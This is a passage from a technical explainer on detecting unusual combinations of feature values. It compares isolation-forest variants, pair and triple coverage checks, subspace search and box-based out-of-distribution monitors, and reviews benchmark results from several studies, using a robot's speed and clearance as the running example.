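A tree for the robot might start from five training states, given as speed and clearance: (−1.5, −1.3), (−0.4, −0.2), (0.6, 0.5), (1.3, 1.4) and (1.7, 1.8). The first cut, at a speed of 0.2, puts the last three in the fast branch. Within that branch, a cut at a clearance of 0.9 splits off (0.6, 0.5), and a cut at a speed of 1.4 separates the remaining two. The fast-and-narrow state (+1.5, −1.5) goes to the fast branch and then to the narrow side, so its depth is 2. The fast-and-wide state (+1.5, +1.5) has a depth of 3. Since c(5) is 2.57, this tree alone would give the fast-and-narrow state a score of 0.58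 and the fast-and-wide state a score of 0.44. Other random cuts could reverse the order, which is why the method averages many trees.

The forest also takes little compute to run. According to Hîji, the time to score a state is proportional to the number of trees times the logarithm of the subsample size, so it hardly depends on the number of features.

### Between a range check and a joint detector

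Each cut uses one feature, as a range check does. But the second cut in the example applied only to fast states, so a state reaches that branch only with a combination of speed above 0.2 and clearance below 0.9.

An idealised case shows how much this contributes. Suppose a subsample's 256 states are evenly spaced along the diagonal from (−1.73, −1.73) to (+1.73, +1.73), which keeps both standard deviations at 1. *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for the average depth with one feature. The formula also covers states on the diagonal, where speed and clearance are equal. The table ignores the limit of eight cuts, and its last column is for a forest in which each tree uses only one feature.

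| Speed, clearance | Average depth | Score | Depth with one feature per tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 10.9 | 0.48 | 10.9 |
| 1.5, 1.5 (fast-and-wide) | 9.5 | 0.53 | 9.5 |
| 1.5, −1.5 (fast-and-narrow) | 6.9 | 0.63 | 9.5 |
| 1.73, 1.73 (end of the line) | 6.1 | 0.66 | 6.1 |
| 5, −5 | 6.1 | 0.66 | 6.1 |

The isolation forest responds to the new combination. Most cuts on speed keep the fast states and most cuts on clearance keep the narrow ones, so both kinds of cut remove other states from the branch that holds the fast-and-narrow state. Trees that used one feature each would give the two example states the same depth. Zheng and colleagues used four nearly collinear points to prove that a forest's depth is not simply the average of single-feature depths. The two differed only slightly in their example, at 491/288 and 492/288.

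The last two rows show a weakness. Every cut falls between training values, so a new state always ends up in a branch with some training state, however far away that state is. In this example, a speed of +5 with a clearance of −5 gets the same score as the ordinary state at the end of the line. No state can score higher than that, so a threshold that passes all the training states would never raise an alarm.

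The forest has similar trouble with gaps in the middle of the data. Zheng and colleagues show that, with one feature, the depth of a new value lies on a straight line between the depths of its two neighbours. A value in a wide gap between clusters therefore looks about as ordinary as the states at the edges of the gap. Even when such a value is in the training data, the forest is less sensitive to it than a nearest-neighbour score is. For the value to stand out, the gap on each side must be wide enough, and the required width grows with the square root of the number of ordinary states. The forest does have the advantage of not needing a choice of k, since a badly chosen k can make a nearest-neighbour score miss anomalies.

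### Bands and ghost clusters

*Extended Isolation Forest* (Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner, 2018) maps the scores for simple two-feature data and finds patterns that are not in the data. For a single round cluster, the score should depend only on distance from the centre, but bands of low scores extended from the cluster parallel to the axes. A point near (4, 0) scored as more familiar than one near (3, 3), although both are about equally far from the centre. The bands appear because the many cuts through the cluster continue beyond it in straight lines, so more of them affect a point that is within the cluster's range on one feature.

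With two clusters, the bands cross and create "ghost" clusters where there are no data. Hariri and colleagues centred their clusters on (0, 10) and (10, 0), and the map showed ghosts near (0, 0) and (10, 10). If the robot had two driving modes, slow in narrow passages and fast in wide ones, the ghosts would be at fast-and-narrow and slow-and-wide. Suppose the first cut separates the modes by speed. A fast-and-narrow state then goes with the fast cluster, where its speed is typical, so further cuts on speed take a long time to isolate it. If the first cut separates the modes by clearance instead, the state goes with the narrow cluster, where its clearance is typical, and further cuts on clearance take just as long.

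The third test used points scattered around a sine curve. The forest treated the whole area as one rectangular block, so a point between two hills of the curve got a low score.

### Cutting along random slopes

The *extended isolation forest* by Hariri and colleagues replaces each cut with a line of random slope, or a plane if there are more than two features. It picks a random direction v and a random point p within the ranges of the states in the branch, then sends a state x to one side if (x − p) · v ≤ 0 and to the other otherwise. The *extension level* sets how many features each cut combines. Level 0 uses one feature, as in the standard forest, level 1 uses two, and the highest level uses all of them.

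Hariri and colleagues trained both forests on 2,000 points from each of the three artificial shapes, then added 200 anomalies. They also used real benchmark data. The table gives the AUROC and the area under the precision–recall curve, both as percentages.

| Data | AUROC, standard | AUROC, extended | Precision–recall, standard | Precision–recall, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 91.9 | 99.9 | 80.0 | 99.9 |
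| Two clusters | 86.9 | 99.9 | 30.3 | 99.7 |
| Sine curve | 80.9 | 92.4 | 43.0 | 50.4 |
| Cardio | 88.8 | 91.5 | 46.6 | 48.3 |
| Ionosphere | 85.0 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| Mammography | 85.9 | 86.2 | 42.0 | 42.7 |
| Satellite | 71.4 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 80.8 |

The ghosts hurt detection most with two clusters, where sloped cuts more than tripled the precision–recall figure. The gains on real data were much smaller. The paper also reports a large gain on a fifth real dataset, ForestCover, but all four figures are identical to those for the sine curve, so they are probably a copying error.

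In round clusters with three and four features, the scores of points equally far from the center varied less at each higher extension level. Hariri and colleagues also tried rotating each subsample by a random angle and then making ordinary cuts. This removed the ghosts too, but they preferred sloped cuts because it's unclear how to choose the rotation with more than two features.

Sloped cuts also help isolate new combinations because they can cross an empty corner of the box and leave all the training states on one side. A new state in that corner lands in the empty branch and is isolated immediately, although Hîji describes such branches as a waste of time since they don't divide the training data. If the training states form a thin line along one diagonal of a square, about 11% of first cuts would isolate a state in either of the other two corners this way.

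The *generalised isolation forest* removes these empty branches. It projects the training states onto the random direction and cuts between the lowest and highest projections, so both sides always contain training states. According to Hîji, this builds trees faster and is about as accurate. However, in such comparisons the trees are often built from data that includes the anomalies, so an anomaly can have a branch to itself. A robot's new combination is not in the training data, so removing the empty branches could make it harder to detect.

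### Irrelevant features and mixed units

A standard isolation forest can detect a new combination of speed and clearance only in trees where the state's path includes cuts on both. If the path has eight cuts, the chance of this is 99% with two features, 31% with ten and 0.5% with 100. In a forest of 100 trees with 100 features, the combination would affect the path in about 0.5 trees on average.

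In a later evaluation, Liu, Ting and Zhou reported that isolation forests work well with many irrelevant features, even when the training sample contains no anomalies. This may depend on the kind of anomaly. A state that is extreme on one of 100 features needs only one cut on that feature, and about 8% of eight-cut paths include one.

Using all the features in every cut doesn't solve the problem, because random directions almost always miss speed minus clearance, as they do for projection depth. At extension level 1, each cut combines two features, but only one of the 4,950 possible pairs is the right one. *Distribution and volume based scoring for Isolation Forests* (2023) describes PIDForest, a variant that instead selects the most relevant features for its cuts. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) lets the user tilt the random cuts so that they isolate unusual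 values of a chosen feature earlier or later than those of other features. That helps if an engineer already knows which features matter.

Sloped cuts also depend on units, whereas the standard forest gives the same results whether clearance is in metres or millimetres. If speed varies by 0.5 metres per second and clearance by 500 millimetres, clearance will determine almost every sloped cut, and the forest will miss unusual combinations of the two. Standardising the features first prevents this. Hariri and colleagues suggest a lower extension level when the features' ranges differ greatly, and expect the standard forest to do best if nearly all the variation is in one feature.

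### Do sloped or curved cuts help on real data?

Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2023), in *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data*, compared detectors on 52 real datasets after rescaling every feature. The extended forest had an average AUROC of 77.3 and the standard one 76.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. They tested only extension levels 1 to 3. They also point out that little is known about which kinds of anomaly common benchmarks contain, so the extended forest could have a larger advantage on new combinations than the average suggests.

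How a tree computes its score can matter more than the slope of its cuts. In *Isolation forests* (2021), an extended forest's AUROC on the Waveform data rose from 76 to 85 when the score used the density of points instead of depth. On the Thyroid data, the same change lowered the AUROC from 96 to 94.

Other variants change the shape of the cuts. *Function Based Isolation Forest (FuBIF)* (2025) lists one that divides the data with spheres. The deep isolation forest, from *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (2022), passes the data through neural networks with random, untrained weights and makes ordinary single-feature cuts on the outputs. These cuts are curved in the original features and are meant to catch anomalies that straight cuts don't isolate any sooner than normal points. *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (2025) applies the method to unusual traffic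 situations.

*Robust Isolation Forest using Soft Sparse Random Projection and Valley Emphasis Method* (Kang and Kim, 2025) tests several variants on 24 datasets. The sparse forest makes sloped cuts but leaves out most features at random to limit the effect of irrelevant ones. The paper's own method, RiForest, selects from original features and random slopes, giving preference to those along which the data are unevenly spread, and cuts where few states lie. The table gives AUROC as a percentage.

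| Data | Features | Standard | Generalised | Sparse | Deep | RiForest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 10 | 87 | 94 | 91 | 96 | 87 |
| Satellite | 36 | 71 | 68 | 68 | 74 | 85 |
| Annthyroid | 6 | 81 | 68 | 76 | 68 | 91 |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 70 | 53 | 54 | 57 | 80 |
| Wine | 13 | 77 | 76 | 80 | 40 | 89 |
| Average of all 24 | | 81 | 80 | 80 | 77 | 83 |

On average, neither sloped nor curved cuts beat the standard forest. They helped considerably on the forest cover data but did much worse on the handwritten digits. Kang and Kim found that anomalies stand out more on an original feature in some datasets, such as Wine and Annthyroid, and on a sloped direction in others, such as Cardio. Without labelled anomalies, an engineer can't easily tell which kind of data she has, so Kang and Kim recommend using both single-feature and sloped cuts. RiForest's lead is probably somewhat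 overstated, because they chose its number of random slopes by experiment, though they tuned the sparse forest too.

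## What lies between single-feature ranges and a full joint model?

A range check doesn't test any relations between features, while a full joint model of 20 features needs more data than most engineers have. Some intermediate methods check small groups of features together. Others split the training data into parts and check the ranges within each part.

### Listing the pairs and triples that occurred

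The simplest such method lists every pair of values in the training data and raises an alarm when a new state contains a pair not on the list. An engineer first has to divide continuous features into intervals. Suppose she cuts the robot's speed and clearance at −1 and +1, so that speed is slow, medium or fast and clearance is narrow, medium or wide. Seven of the nine pairs are then common in training, while fast with narrow and slow with wide would each occur about once in seven million moments. The check flags the fast-and-narrow state with practically no false alarms. But a speed of +1.5 with a clearance of −0.9 counts as fast with medium clearance and passes, although its D² is 29.

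Software testers use such lists to measure *t-way coverage*, the share of all possible value combinations of t features that a set of tests contains. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, gives an example with four yes/no inputs. These form six pairs, each with four value combinations, and the tests contain 19 of the 24 combinations, so 2-way coverage is 79%. Tests of real software also omit combinations. A set of nearly 7,500 tests for NASA spacecraft software did not include every pair of values, and engineers' tests at Bombardier Transportation included 78.6% of the pairs on average but only 57% of the triples.

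Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted the measure to compare datasets in machine learning. If T is the set of t-way value combinations in the deployment data and S is the set in the training data, their measure is

|T \ S| / |T|,

the share of combinations in deployment that never occurred in training. Kuhn and colleagues mention a simulated vehicle that has driven in snow under clouds and on dry roads in sunshine, but never in snow and sunshine together. Each value is familiar, but the pair would appear in T and not in S.

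Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. The table is calculated for independent features, each with ten equally common values. Its last column gives the number of training states that keeps false alarms at 1% or less.

| Features per group | Groups | Value combinations | Training states needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 200 | 70 |
| 2 | 190 | 19,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 1,140,000 | 12,000 |
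| 4 | 4,845 | 48,450,000 | 130,000 |
| 6 | 38,760 | 38,760,000,000 | 15,000,000 |

With only 1,000 training states, a new ordinary state would contain about 420 triples that were absent from the training data. Real features need more data than the table suggests, because some of their values are rare.

### How many inputs does a software fault need?

Checking small groups of features is enough if failures rarely depend on more than a few features at once. There is good evidence that this holds for conventional software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, collected studies that counted how many conditions had to hold for a failure to occur. Of 342 recalls of medical devices with faulty software, 109 had records detailed enough to analyse. Testing all pairs of settings would have found 97% of those faults, and the most complex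 one needed four conditions. In an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues also analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system, where single values accounted for 67% of failures, groups of up to two for 93%, and groups of up to three for 98%.

Testing pairs was less effective for the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. It found over 80% of the planner's correctness and convergence errors, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. Some famous failures, though, needed only one unusual value. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity was higher than its predecessor's had ever been, and a range check could have flagged that velocity.

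These results make thorough testing practical. A device with 20 inputs that each take ten values has 10²⁰ possible settings, but 180 tests can include every pair of values, because each test contains 190 pairs. Covering every combination of four values takes roughly 20,000 tests. A tester can choose tests to cover missing combinations, but a training log contains only those that happened to occur.

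Rare combinations can still cause great damage. On 28 August 2023, the flight-planning system of NATS, the UK's air traffic control company, failed. The cause was a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly that contained two waypoints with the code DVL, one at Devils Lake in North Dakota and one at Deauville in northern France. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) appointed a panel to investigate, and the panel's final report, *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure*, came out in 2024. According to The Independent, the panel's interim report found that 300,000 people had flights cancelled and another 400,000 were delayed.

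BTW Media describes the flight plan as valid, with a rare combination of attributes. The ambiguous code helped make the system place the flight's exit from UK airspace before its entry, and the system stopped processing plans automatically. The backup had separate power and data feeds but ran the same software. It received the same plan and failed within about 20 seconds.

A check of each waypoint would have passed this plan, because both places are real. A list of familiar pairs would hardly have been better. With 5,000 waypoint codes there are over 12 million pairs, so many ordinary plans would contain a pair not on the list. An engineer would have needed to add a feature for the relation between waypoints, such as whether a route contains the same code twice.

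### Does the evidence carry over to learned models?

A conventional program often fails in a branch that runs only when a few conditions hold at once. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* gives the example of an altitude of 0 and a volume below 2.2. A neural network usually combines all its inputs in every output, so there is no obvious reason for its errors to depend on only a few of them.

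In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images and then gave it 10,000 images at each of several rotations. They described every image by four features: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, its brightness in four levels, and which of 25 regions it falls into after an autoencoder compresses it. Each image therefore contains six pairs of values.

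| Rotation | Images with an unseen pair | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the rest | Share of value pairs not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 161 | 81% | 96% | 7% |
| 30° | 375 | 51% | 76% | 5% |
| 45° | 1,683 | 18% | 49% | 10% |
| 60° | 2,126 | 10% | 31% | 7% |
| 90° | 3,152 | 9% | 21% | 9% |

At every rotation, the network did much worse on images with an unseen pair. This gap depended on the exact pairs, not just the region. When Cody and colleagues instead set aside all images from any region that contained an unseen pair, the gap halved at 45° and reversed at 90°.

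However, familiar pairs did not guarantee accuracy. At 90°, the network misread 79% of the 6,848 images that contained only familiar pairs. The share of the rotated images' value pairs that were missing from training also hardly changed as overall accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. The share of training pairs missing from the rotated images did rise steadily as accuracy fell, but a detector can't calculate that for a single new state. Two of the four features also require the correct digit, which a system in use would not know.

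Cody and colleagues present their results as a rebuttal of Li and colleagues, who found no correlation between coverage and errors on natural inputs. The rebuttal is only partial, because Li and colleagues measured coverage of the neurons inside a network. The correlation also disappeared when Cody and colleagues left out the autoencoder region, because the other features barely change when an image rotates. The choice of features therefore matters at least as much as the size of the groups, and the experiment gives no evidence of an upper limit like the six conditions found in software.

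### When every pair is familiar

Suppose a hallway light is on when exactly one of its two switches is up, so the light is the *exclusive-or* of the switches. The training data contains four states: both switches down with the light off, both up with the light off, and each switch up alone with the light on. Any two of the three features (the two switches and the light) take all four combinations of values, so all 12 value pairs occur. But four of the eight possible triples never occur, including both switches down with the light on, which would indicate a wiring fault.

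A pair check accepts all eight states. A Mahalanobis distance check does too, because if the four training states are equally common, every correlation is zero and D² is 3 for every state. A vine copula, also built from pairs, would miss the fault under its usual simplifying assumption that the conditional relation between two features doesn't change with the value of a third. Here, the relation between one switch and the light reverses when the other switch moves.

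Checking triples solves this case, but the same problem can occur with groups of any size. Suppose the last of 20 yes/no features shows whether an odd number of the other 19 are on. Any group of up to 19 features can then take every combination of values, but half of the 1,048,576 combinations of all 20 can't occur. Digital systems use such parity bits to detect transmission errors. An engineer who knows such a rule can check it directly, which is much easier than finding it from data.

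### Searching for groups worth checking

A robot with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, and most of them contain no useful relation. *Subspace search* looks for the groups of features that do. In *HiCS*, Keller, Müller and Böhm (2012) measure how far each group departs from independence, which they call its *contrast*:

1. Pick one feature of the group at random, and restrict each of the others to a random interval.
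2. Compare the chosen feature's distribution among the remaining training states with its distribution in all of them, using a statistical test.
3. Repeat this many times and average the differences.

If the features are independent, restricting some of them leaves the distribution of the others unchanged. Among the tenth of training moments with the lowest clearance, the robot's speed averages −1.58 with a standard deviation of 0.57, instead of 0 and 1. An unrelated feature, such as battery voltage, would keep the same distribution. The search would therefore select speed and clearance, and HiCS would run a detector such as the local outlier factor on those two features alone. This helps with the problem in the nearest-neighbours section, where 98 irrelevant features hid the fast-and-narrow state.

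Ignoring groups with low contrast is usually reasonable, because if two features are independent, all combinations of their familiar values eventually occur. But HiCS builds larger groups from pairs with high contrast, and the pairs in the light-switch example have no contrast. If there were many other features, the search would probably discard these pairs before it tested all three features together. HiCS also averages the novelty scores from the selected groups, so a state that breaks only one of 100 relations may still get an ordinary overall score.

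### Replacing one large box with many small ones

Another approach keeps the ranges but applies them to smaller parts of the data. The monitor by Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, which earlier sections described with a single box, splits the training data by class, divides each class into clusters, and draws a box around each cluster. It raises an alarm if a new state falls outside every box for the class the network predicts.

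If one of the robot's boxes held all training states with a speed above 1, its clearance range would start at about 0 with 1,000 training states. The fast-and-narrow state, with a clearance of −1.5, would be outside that box. When the data follow a thin diagonal line through d features, k equal boxes along the line fill only k^(1−d) of the large box's volume. With ten boxes and ten features, that is a billionth.

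The method needs a very large number of boxes when a system has many separate relations. Suppose 20 features form ten unrelated pairs like speed and clearance, and each pair needs three boxes. Boxes over all 20 features would have to cover every combination of these, which takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 boxes. A pair check would need at most 190 small tables, one for each pair of features.

Small boxes also cause more false alarms. If a cluster has m training states, a new state from the same cluster falls outside their range on any given feature with probability 2/(m + 1). With 71 states and 512 features, a new state would be out of range on about 14 features on average, so a strict monitor would reject nearly everything.

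Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, therefore count the features out of range instead of raising an alarm at the first one. Their detector works on a trained image classifier:

1. For each channel (a pattern detector that the network applies across the image), record the highest output, the lowest output and the share of positions with a positive output. Add the features of the network's last hidden layer.
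2. Group the training images of each class into clusters, using only the shares. The number of clusters is the square root of the number of images, or about 70 per class for CIFAR-10.
3. Draw a box around each cluster, using all the recorded features.
4. For a new image, count the features outside each box of the predicted class and take the lowest count as the score.

A weighted version averages this score over all classes, weighting each class by the probability the classifier gives it. The table compares both versions with other detectors by AUROC. The last column gives the best result among seven methods that don't rely mainly on distance.

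| Training images | Novel images | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Boxes | Weighted boxes | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Very different | 89.7 | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Very different | 69.4 | 82.4 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Very different | 74.3 | 90.2 | 91.8 | 95.1 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 84.2 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
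| CIFAR-100 | Similar | 58.7 | 80.2 | 77.5 | 80.0 | 81.3 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Similar | 55.4 | 71.1 | 75.5 | 78.6 | 81.4 |

Without any tuning on validation data, Yahiaoui and colleagues' box-based method outperforms the plain Mahalanobis distance throughout, though its lead over nearest neighbours is less consistent. On ImageNet, part of the weighted version's gain comes from the classifier's uncertainty rather than the shape of the boxes.

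Cluster shape did make a difference. Yahiaoui and colleagues merged clusters based on the distance between their two most distant members, which avoids long, thin clusters. On CIFAR-10, using more of these compact clusters improved detection. With a method that tends to produce elongated clusters, adding more hardly changed the result. A box around an elongated diagonal cluster has empty corners, like the robot's original box.

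On CIFAR-100, using more clusters made the detection of similar images slightly worse. The dataset has only 500 training images per class, or about 23 per cluster, and Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute the decline to unreliable minimum and maximum values.

### Splitting the data before checking each feature

The same approach can help a detector that would otherwise miss unseen combinations. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) uses a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, a neural network made of adjustable curves that each take a single input. Training changes a curve only near the values that occur in the data. The detector compares the trained curves with untrained copies, and a small difference at a value means that the training data had nothing near it. The detector can therefore find gaps inside a feature's range, but since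 each curve takes one feature, it captures only the marginal distributions.

Canevaro and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two features whose training data form an L. A single network's accepted region can't follow that shape. When they split the data into two clusters and trained a network on each, the combined accepted region followed the L. A new state passes if at least one network accepts it.

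They then tested different numbers of parts on CIFAR-10, applying the detector to features from a separate image classifier. With one part, the AUROC averaged 46, no better than guessing, and varied widely between runs. It rose to 90 with five parts and 94 with ten, compared with 92 for nearest neighbours. Using twenty or thirty parts didn't improve it further, perhaps because CIFAR-10 has ten classes and ten clusters already separate most of them.

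Canevaro and colleagues also tried leaving the data unsplit and adding features that combine the original ones, using principal components or an autoencoder. This worked on the L, but on the larger benchmarks it did worse than splitting. Replacing the curves with histograms that only record whether a value occurred lowered the AUROC from 94 to 85, so smoothing between training values also contributed.

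If an engineer splits the training data into parts and sets separate ranges for each, the detector still checks one feature at a time within each part. Suppose the robot's data is split into a slow-and-narrow half and a fast-and-wide half. The fast half's ranges exclude a clearance of −1.5 but include average clearances, so a speed of +2.5 with an average clearance would pass, although its D² is 33. Using more parts would exclude this combination, but each part would have fewer training states for setting its ranges.

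## Do joint detectors beat per-feature ones in tests?

Whether joint detectors beat per-feature ones depends mainly on the anomalies in the test. A joint detector should do better when the anomalies combine ordinary values in new ways. It adds little when they have extreme values on single features, and irrelevant features can then make it less sensitive than a separate check of each feature.

### Tests in which only the dependence changes

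In *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data*, Georg Steinbuss and Klemens Böhm tested detectors on anomalies that differ from ordinary states only in how their values occur together. They made synthetic versions of 19 real datasets with the method described in the section on copulas. They drew the ordinary states from a vine copula model fitted to the real ones, and the anomalies, 5% of each new dataset, from the same model with the dependence removed. They tested an isolation forest, a kernel density estimate, and two neighbour-based methods, each with 5 and with 100 neighbours. The local outlier factor (LOF) with 5 neighbours did best. The isolation forest and both methods with 100 neighbours scored close to 0, where 0 is equivalent to guessing. With 100 neighbours, the methods probably compare each state with too wide a region to detect that it lies outside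 a thin band of data.

The ranking of the methods changed when the anomalies were spread evenly over a box slightly larger than the range of the data. LOF with 5 neighbours was then the worst method.

These tests did not include a purely per-feature detector, but the robot example shows how one would perform. Its anomalies come from the robot that ignores the width of the passage. The first detector in the table sums the squares of the two standardised values, and the last is an ideal detector that uses the exact distributions for both robots.

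| Detector | AUROC | Anomalies caught, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared values | 56 | 0.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76 | About a third |
| Ideal detector | 83 | |

The per-feature detector flags ordinary states five times as often as anomalies. It scores states highest when speed and clearance are both extreme, which happens more often when the two rise and fall together. Its AUROC is still slightly above 50 because the cautious robot also has more states in which both values are close to average.

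Even the ideal detector scores only 83, because the robot that ignores the passage width often chooses a suitable speed by chance. Steinbuss and Böhm also calculated ideal scores for their datasets. An ideal classifier given the distribution of the anomalies did better than one given only the density of ordinary states. Their kernel density estimate ranked states much as the true density did, but it was not the best detector.

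This kind of test also makes detection easier because its anomalies ignore every relation between features instead of just one. Suppose a system has ten independent pairs of features like the robot's speed and clearance. A Mahalanobis distance detector that falsely flags 1% of ordinary states would catch about 97% of anomalies that ignore all ten relations, but only about 18% of those that ignore one. Steinbuss and Böhm acknowledge that anomalies can violate a dependence in infinitely many other ways, including by following a different relation instead of none.

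Han and colleagues used the same construction on 47 datasets in ADBench, where nearest neighbours ranked first on dependency anomalies and LOF second. Nearest neighbours scored poorly in the earlier study because that study used 100 neighbours, whereas Han and colleagues kept each detector's default settings.

Surprisingly, most of the 16 detectors that learn from labelled anomalies did worse on dependency anomalies than nearest neighbours, which uses no labels. Han and colleagues suggest that a partial set of labels can't represent all the forms such anomalies take, and may bias the detector towards the forms it contains. One exception was XGBOD, which passes the scores of several unsupervised detectors to a classifier. Given enough labels, it matched or beat the best unsupervised method.

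### Tests with real anomalies

The advantage of joint detectors largely disappears on real anomalies. ADBench also compares the detectors on 57 datasets with their original anomalies, and Han and colleagues found no unsupervised method statistically better than the rest. The table gives average AUROC, calculated from their results for each dataset. The last column covers five image and five text collections, whose features are outputs of pretrained neural networks.

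| Detector | How it treats features | 47 classical datasets | 10 image and text datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate histograms (HBOS) | One at a time | 74.0 | 61.4 |
| COPOD | One at a time | 74.4 | 61.9 |
| ECOD | One at a time | 73.9 | 62.8 |
| Isolation forest | In successive cuts | 76.2 | 63.3 |
| Distance from clusters (CBLOF) | Jointly | 74.5 | 65.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | Jointly | 69.9 | 66.9 |
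| LOF | Jointly | 61.5 | 64.9 |

On the classical datasets, all three per-feature detectors averaged higher than nearest neighbours and much higher than LOF. But COPOD beat nearest neighbours on 28 of the 47 datasets and lost on 19, a split that could easily be due to chance. Excluding a single dataset, *http*, shrinks COPOD's average lead over nearest neighbours from 4.5 points to 2.5.

The per-feature detectors were also among the fastest, so a joint detector may not be worth the extra computation for an engineer who expects anomalies like the ones in these datasets.

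Nearest neighbours beat COPOD on nine of the ten image and text datasets. The exception was a collection of film reviews, on which all 14 unsupervised detectors scored between 46 and 51, little or no better than guessing. Nearest neighbours may do better because networks tend to spread information about an input over hundreds of outputs, so a new input need not make any single output extreme.

The dependency test did not include these ten datasets, partly because fitting a vine copula to so many features takes too much computation. Steinbuss and Böhm left out some datasets for the same reason. So the tests that isolate dependence don't cover neural network outputs, where joint detectors did relatively well.

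The next table shows individual datasets on which the two kinds of detector differed clearly.

| Data | Features | Histograms | COPOD | ECOD | Nearest neighbours | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels | 12 | 72 | 53 | 46 | 97 | 93 |
| Letter | 32 | 60 | 54 | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Fault | 27 | 51 | 44 | 43 | 73 | 59 |
| Wilt | 5 | 32 | 33 | 39 | 48 | 51 |
| WBC | 9 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 91 | 54 |
| Pendigits | 16 | 93 | 91 | 91 | 73 | 48 |
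| Wine | 13 | 91 | 89 | 71 | 45 | 38 |
| Http | 3 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 3 | 27 |

On the vowel data, COPOD and ECOD performed close to chance while nearest neighbours was almost perfect, so most of these anomalies probably have ordinary values on each feature. The histograms did better than COPOD and ECOD. A histogram can give a high score to a rare value in the middle of a range, but COPOD and ECOD give high scores only to values in the tails.

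### Why the results differ

The WBC and Wilt datasets show how much the results depend on the anomalies. WBC contains samples from breast tumours, with the malignant ones as anomalies, and Wilt contains the satellite images of diseased trees described in the section on copulas. Steinbuss and Böhm mapped each dataset, preserving the distances between samples as far as possible. The malignant samples were far from the benign ones and from each other, while the diseased trees were close to each other and to the ordinary land cover.

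On WBC, extreme values on single features identify nearly all the anomalies. On Wilt, the per-feature detectors did worse than guessing and the joint ones did about as well as guessing. The best of the 14 unsupervised detectors scored only 53. A joint detector can therefore still fail if it is designed to find isolated states and the anomalies form a group close to the ordinary data.

Most benchmark makers don't specify which kinds of anomaly their datasets contain. They usually take a classification dataset, declare one class anomalous and remove most of its members to make it rare. Han and colleagues note that public datasets often mix several types of anomaly, which makes it hard to tell which types a detector finds well. A detector may score a high average only because the benchmark has many anomalies of the type that suits it.

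Some evidence suggests that real anomalies seldom look like pure dependency anomalies. Steinbuss and Böhm trained a classifier to separate ordinary states from anomalies, replacing one group at a time with synthetic data, and tested it on real data. Accuracy hardly changed when they replaced the ordinary states, so the synthetic versions were realistic, but it fell considerably when they replaced the anomalies. It fell least when the synthetic anomalies were spread evenly over the box, but this doesn't prove that real anomalies are spread that way. Steinbuss and Böhm suspect that evenly spread examples teach a classifier the outline of the ordinary data. When they fitted an even spread to the real anomalies, it described them poorly.

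Another difference is that the training data in ADBench contain anomalies. ADBench trains detectors on 70% of each dataset, with the same share of anomalies as in the test data. If the anomalies resemble each other, a new one has close neighbours in the training data and looks familiar. This probably explains why nearest neighbours scored 3 on *http*, which has 2,211 anomalies and only three features. The robot's training data contain no fast-and-narrow states, so ADBench may underestimate how well nearest neighbours would detect an entirely new combination.

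Settings can matter as much as the choice of method. In Steinbuss and Böhm's dependency test, raising the number of neighbours from 5 to 100 took LOF from the best result to almost nothing. Without examples of the anomaly, an engineer can't easily find the right number by experiment. Han and colleagues used default settings for every detector. This is fair in that no method gets special tuning, but it favours methods whose defaults happen to suit the data and those, like COPOD and ECOD, that need no tuning. Two neural networks in the comparison, DeepSVDD and DAGMM, did worse than much simpler detectors. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of tuning the networks without labels.

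The choice of measure also affects the conclusions. When Han and colleagues duplicated the anomalies in their datasets, the AUROC of unsupervised detectors fell, but the area under the precision–recall curve rose. The second measure increases when anomalies become more common, even if the detector ranks states no better. Steinbuss and Böhm used this measure but rescaled it so that guessing always scores 0. Neither measure directly shows how many anomalies a detector will catch at an acceptable false alarm rate. In the robot example, the per-feature detector had an AUROC of 56 but caught almost no anomalies at a false alarm rate of 1%.

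### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has kept ADBench's four types of anomaly. Besides dependency anomalies, these are *global* anomalies, which are spread over the whole box; *local* anomalies, which lie just outside a cluster of ordinary data; and *clustered* anomalies, which form their own group. In the original comparison, the ranking of unsupervised detectors differed by type. LOF was best on local anomalies but poor on clustered ones, on which a one-class support vector machine did best. *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026) cites ADBench as evidence that no unsupervised method is consistently robust across datasets, anomaly types and levels of noise.

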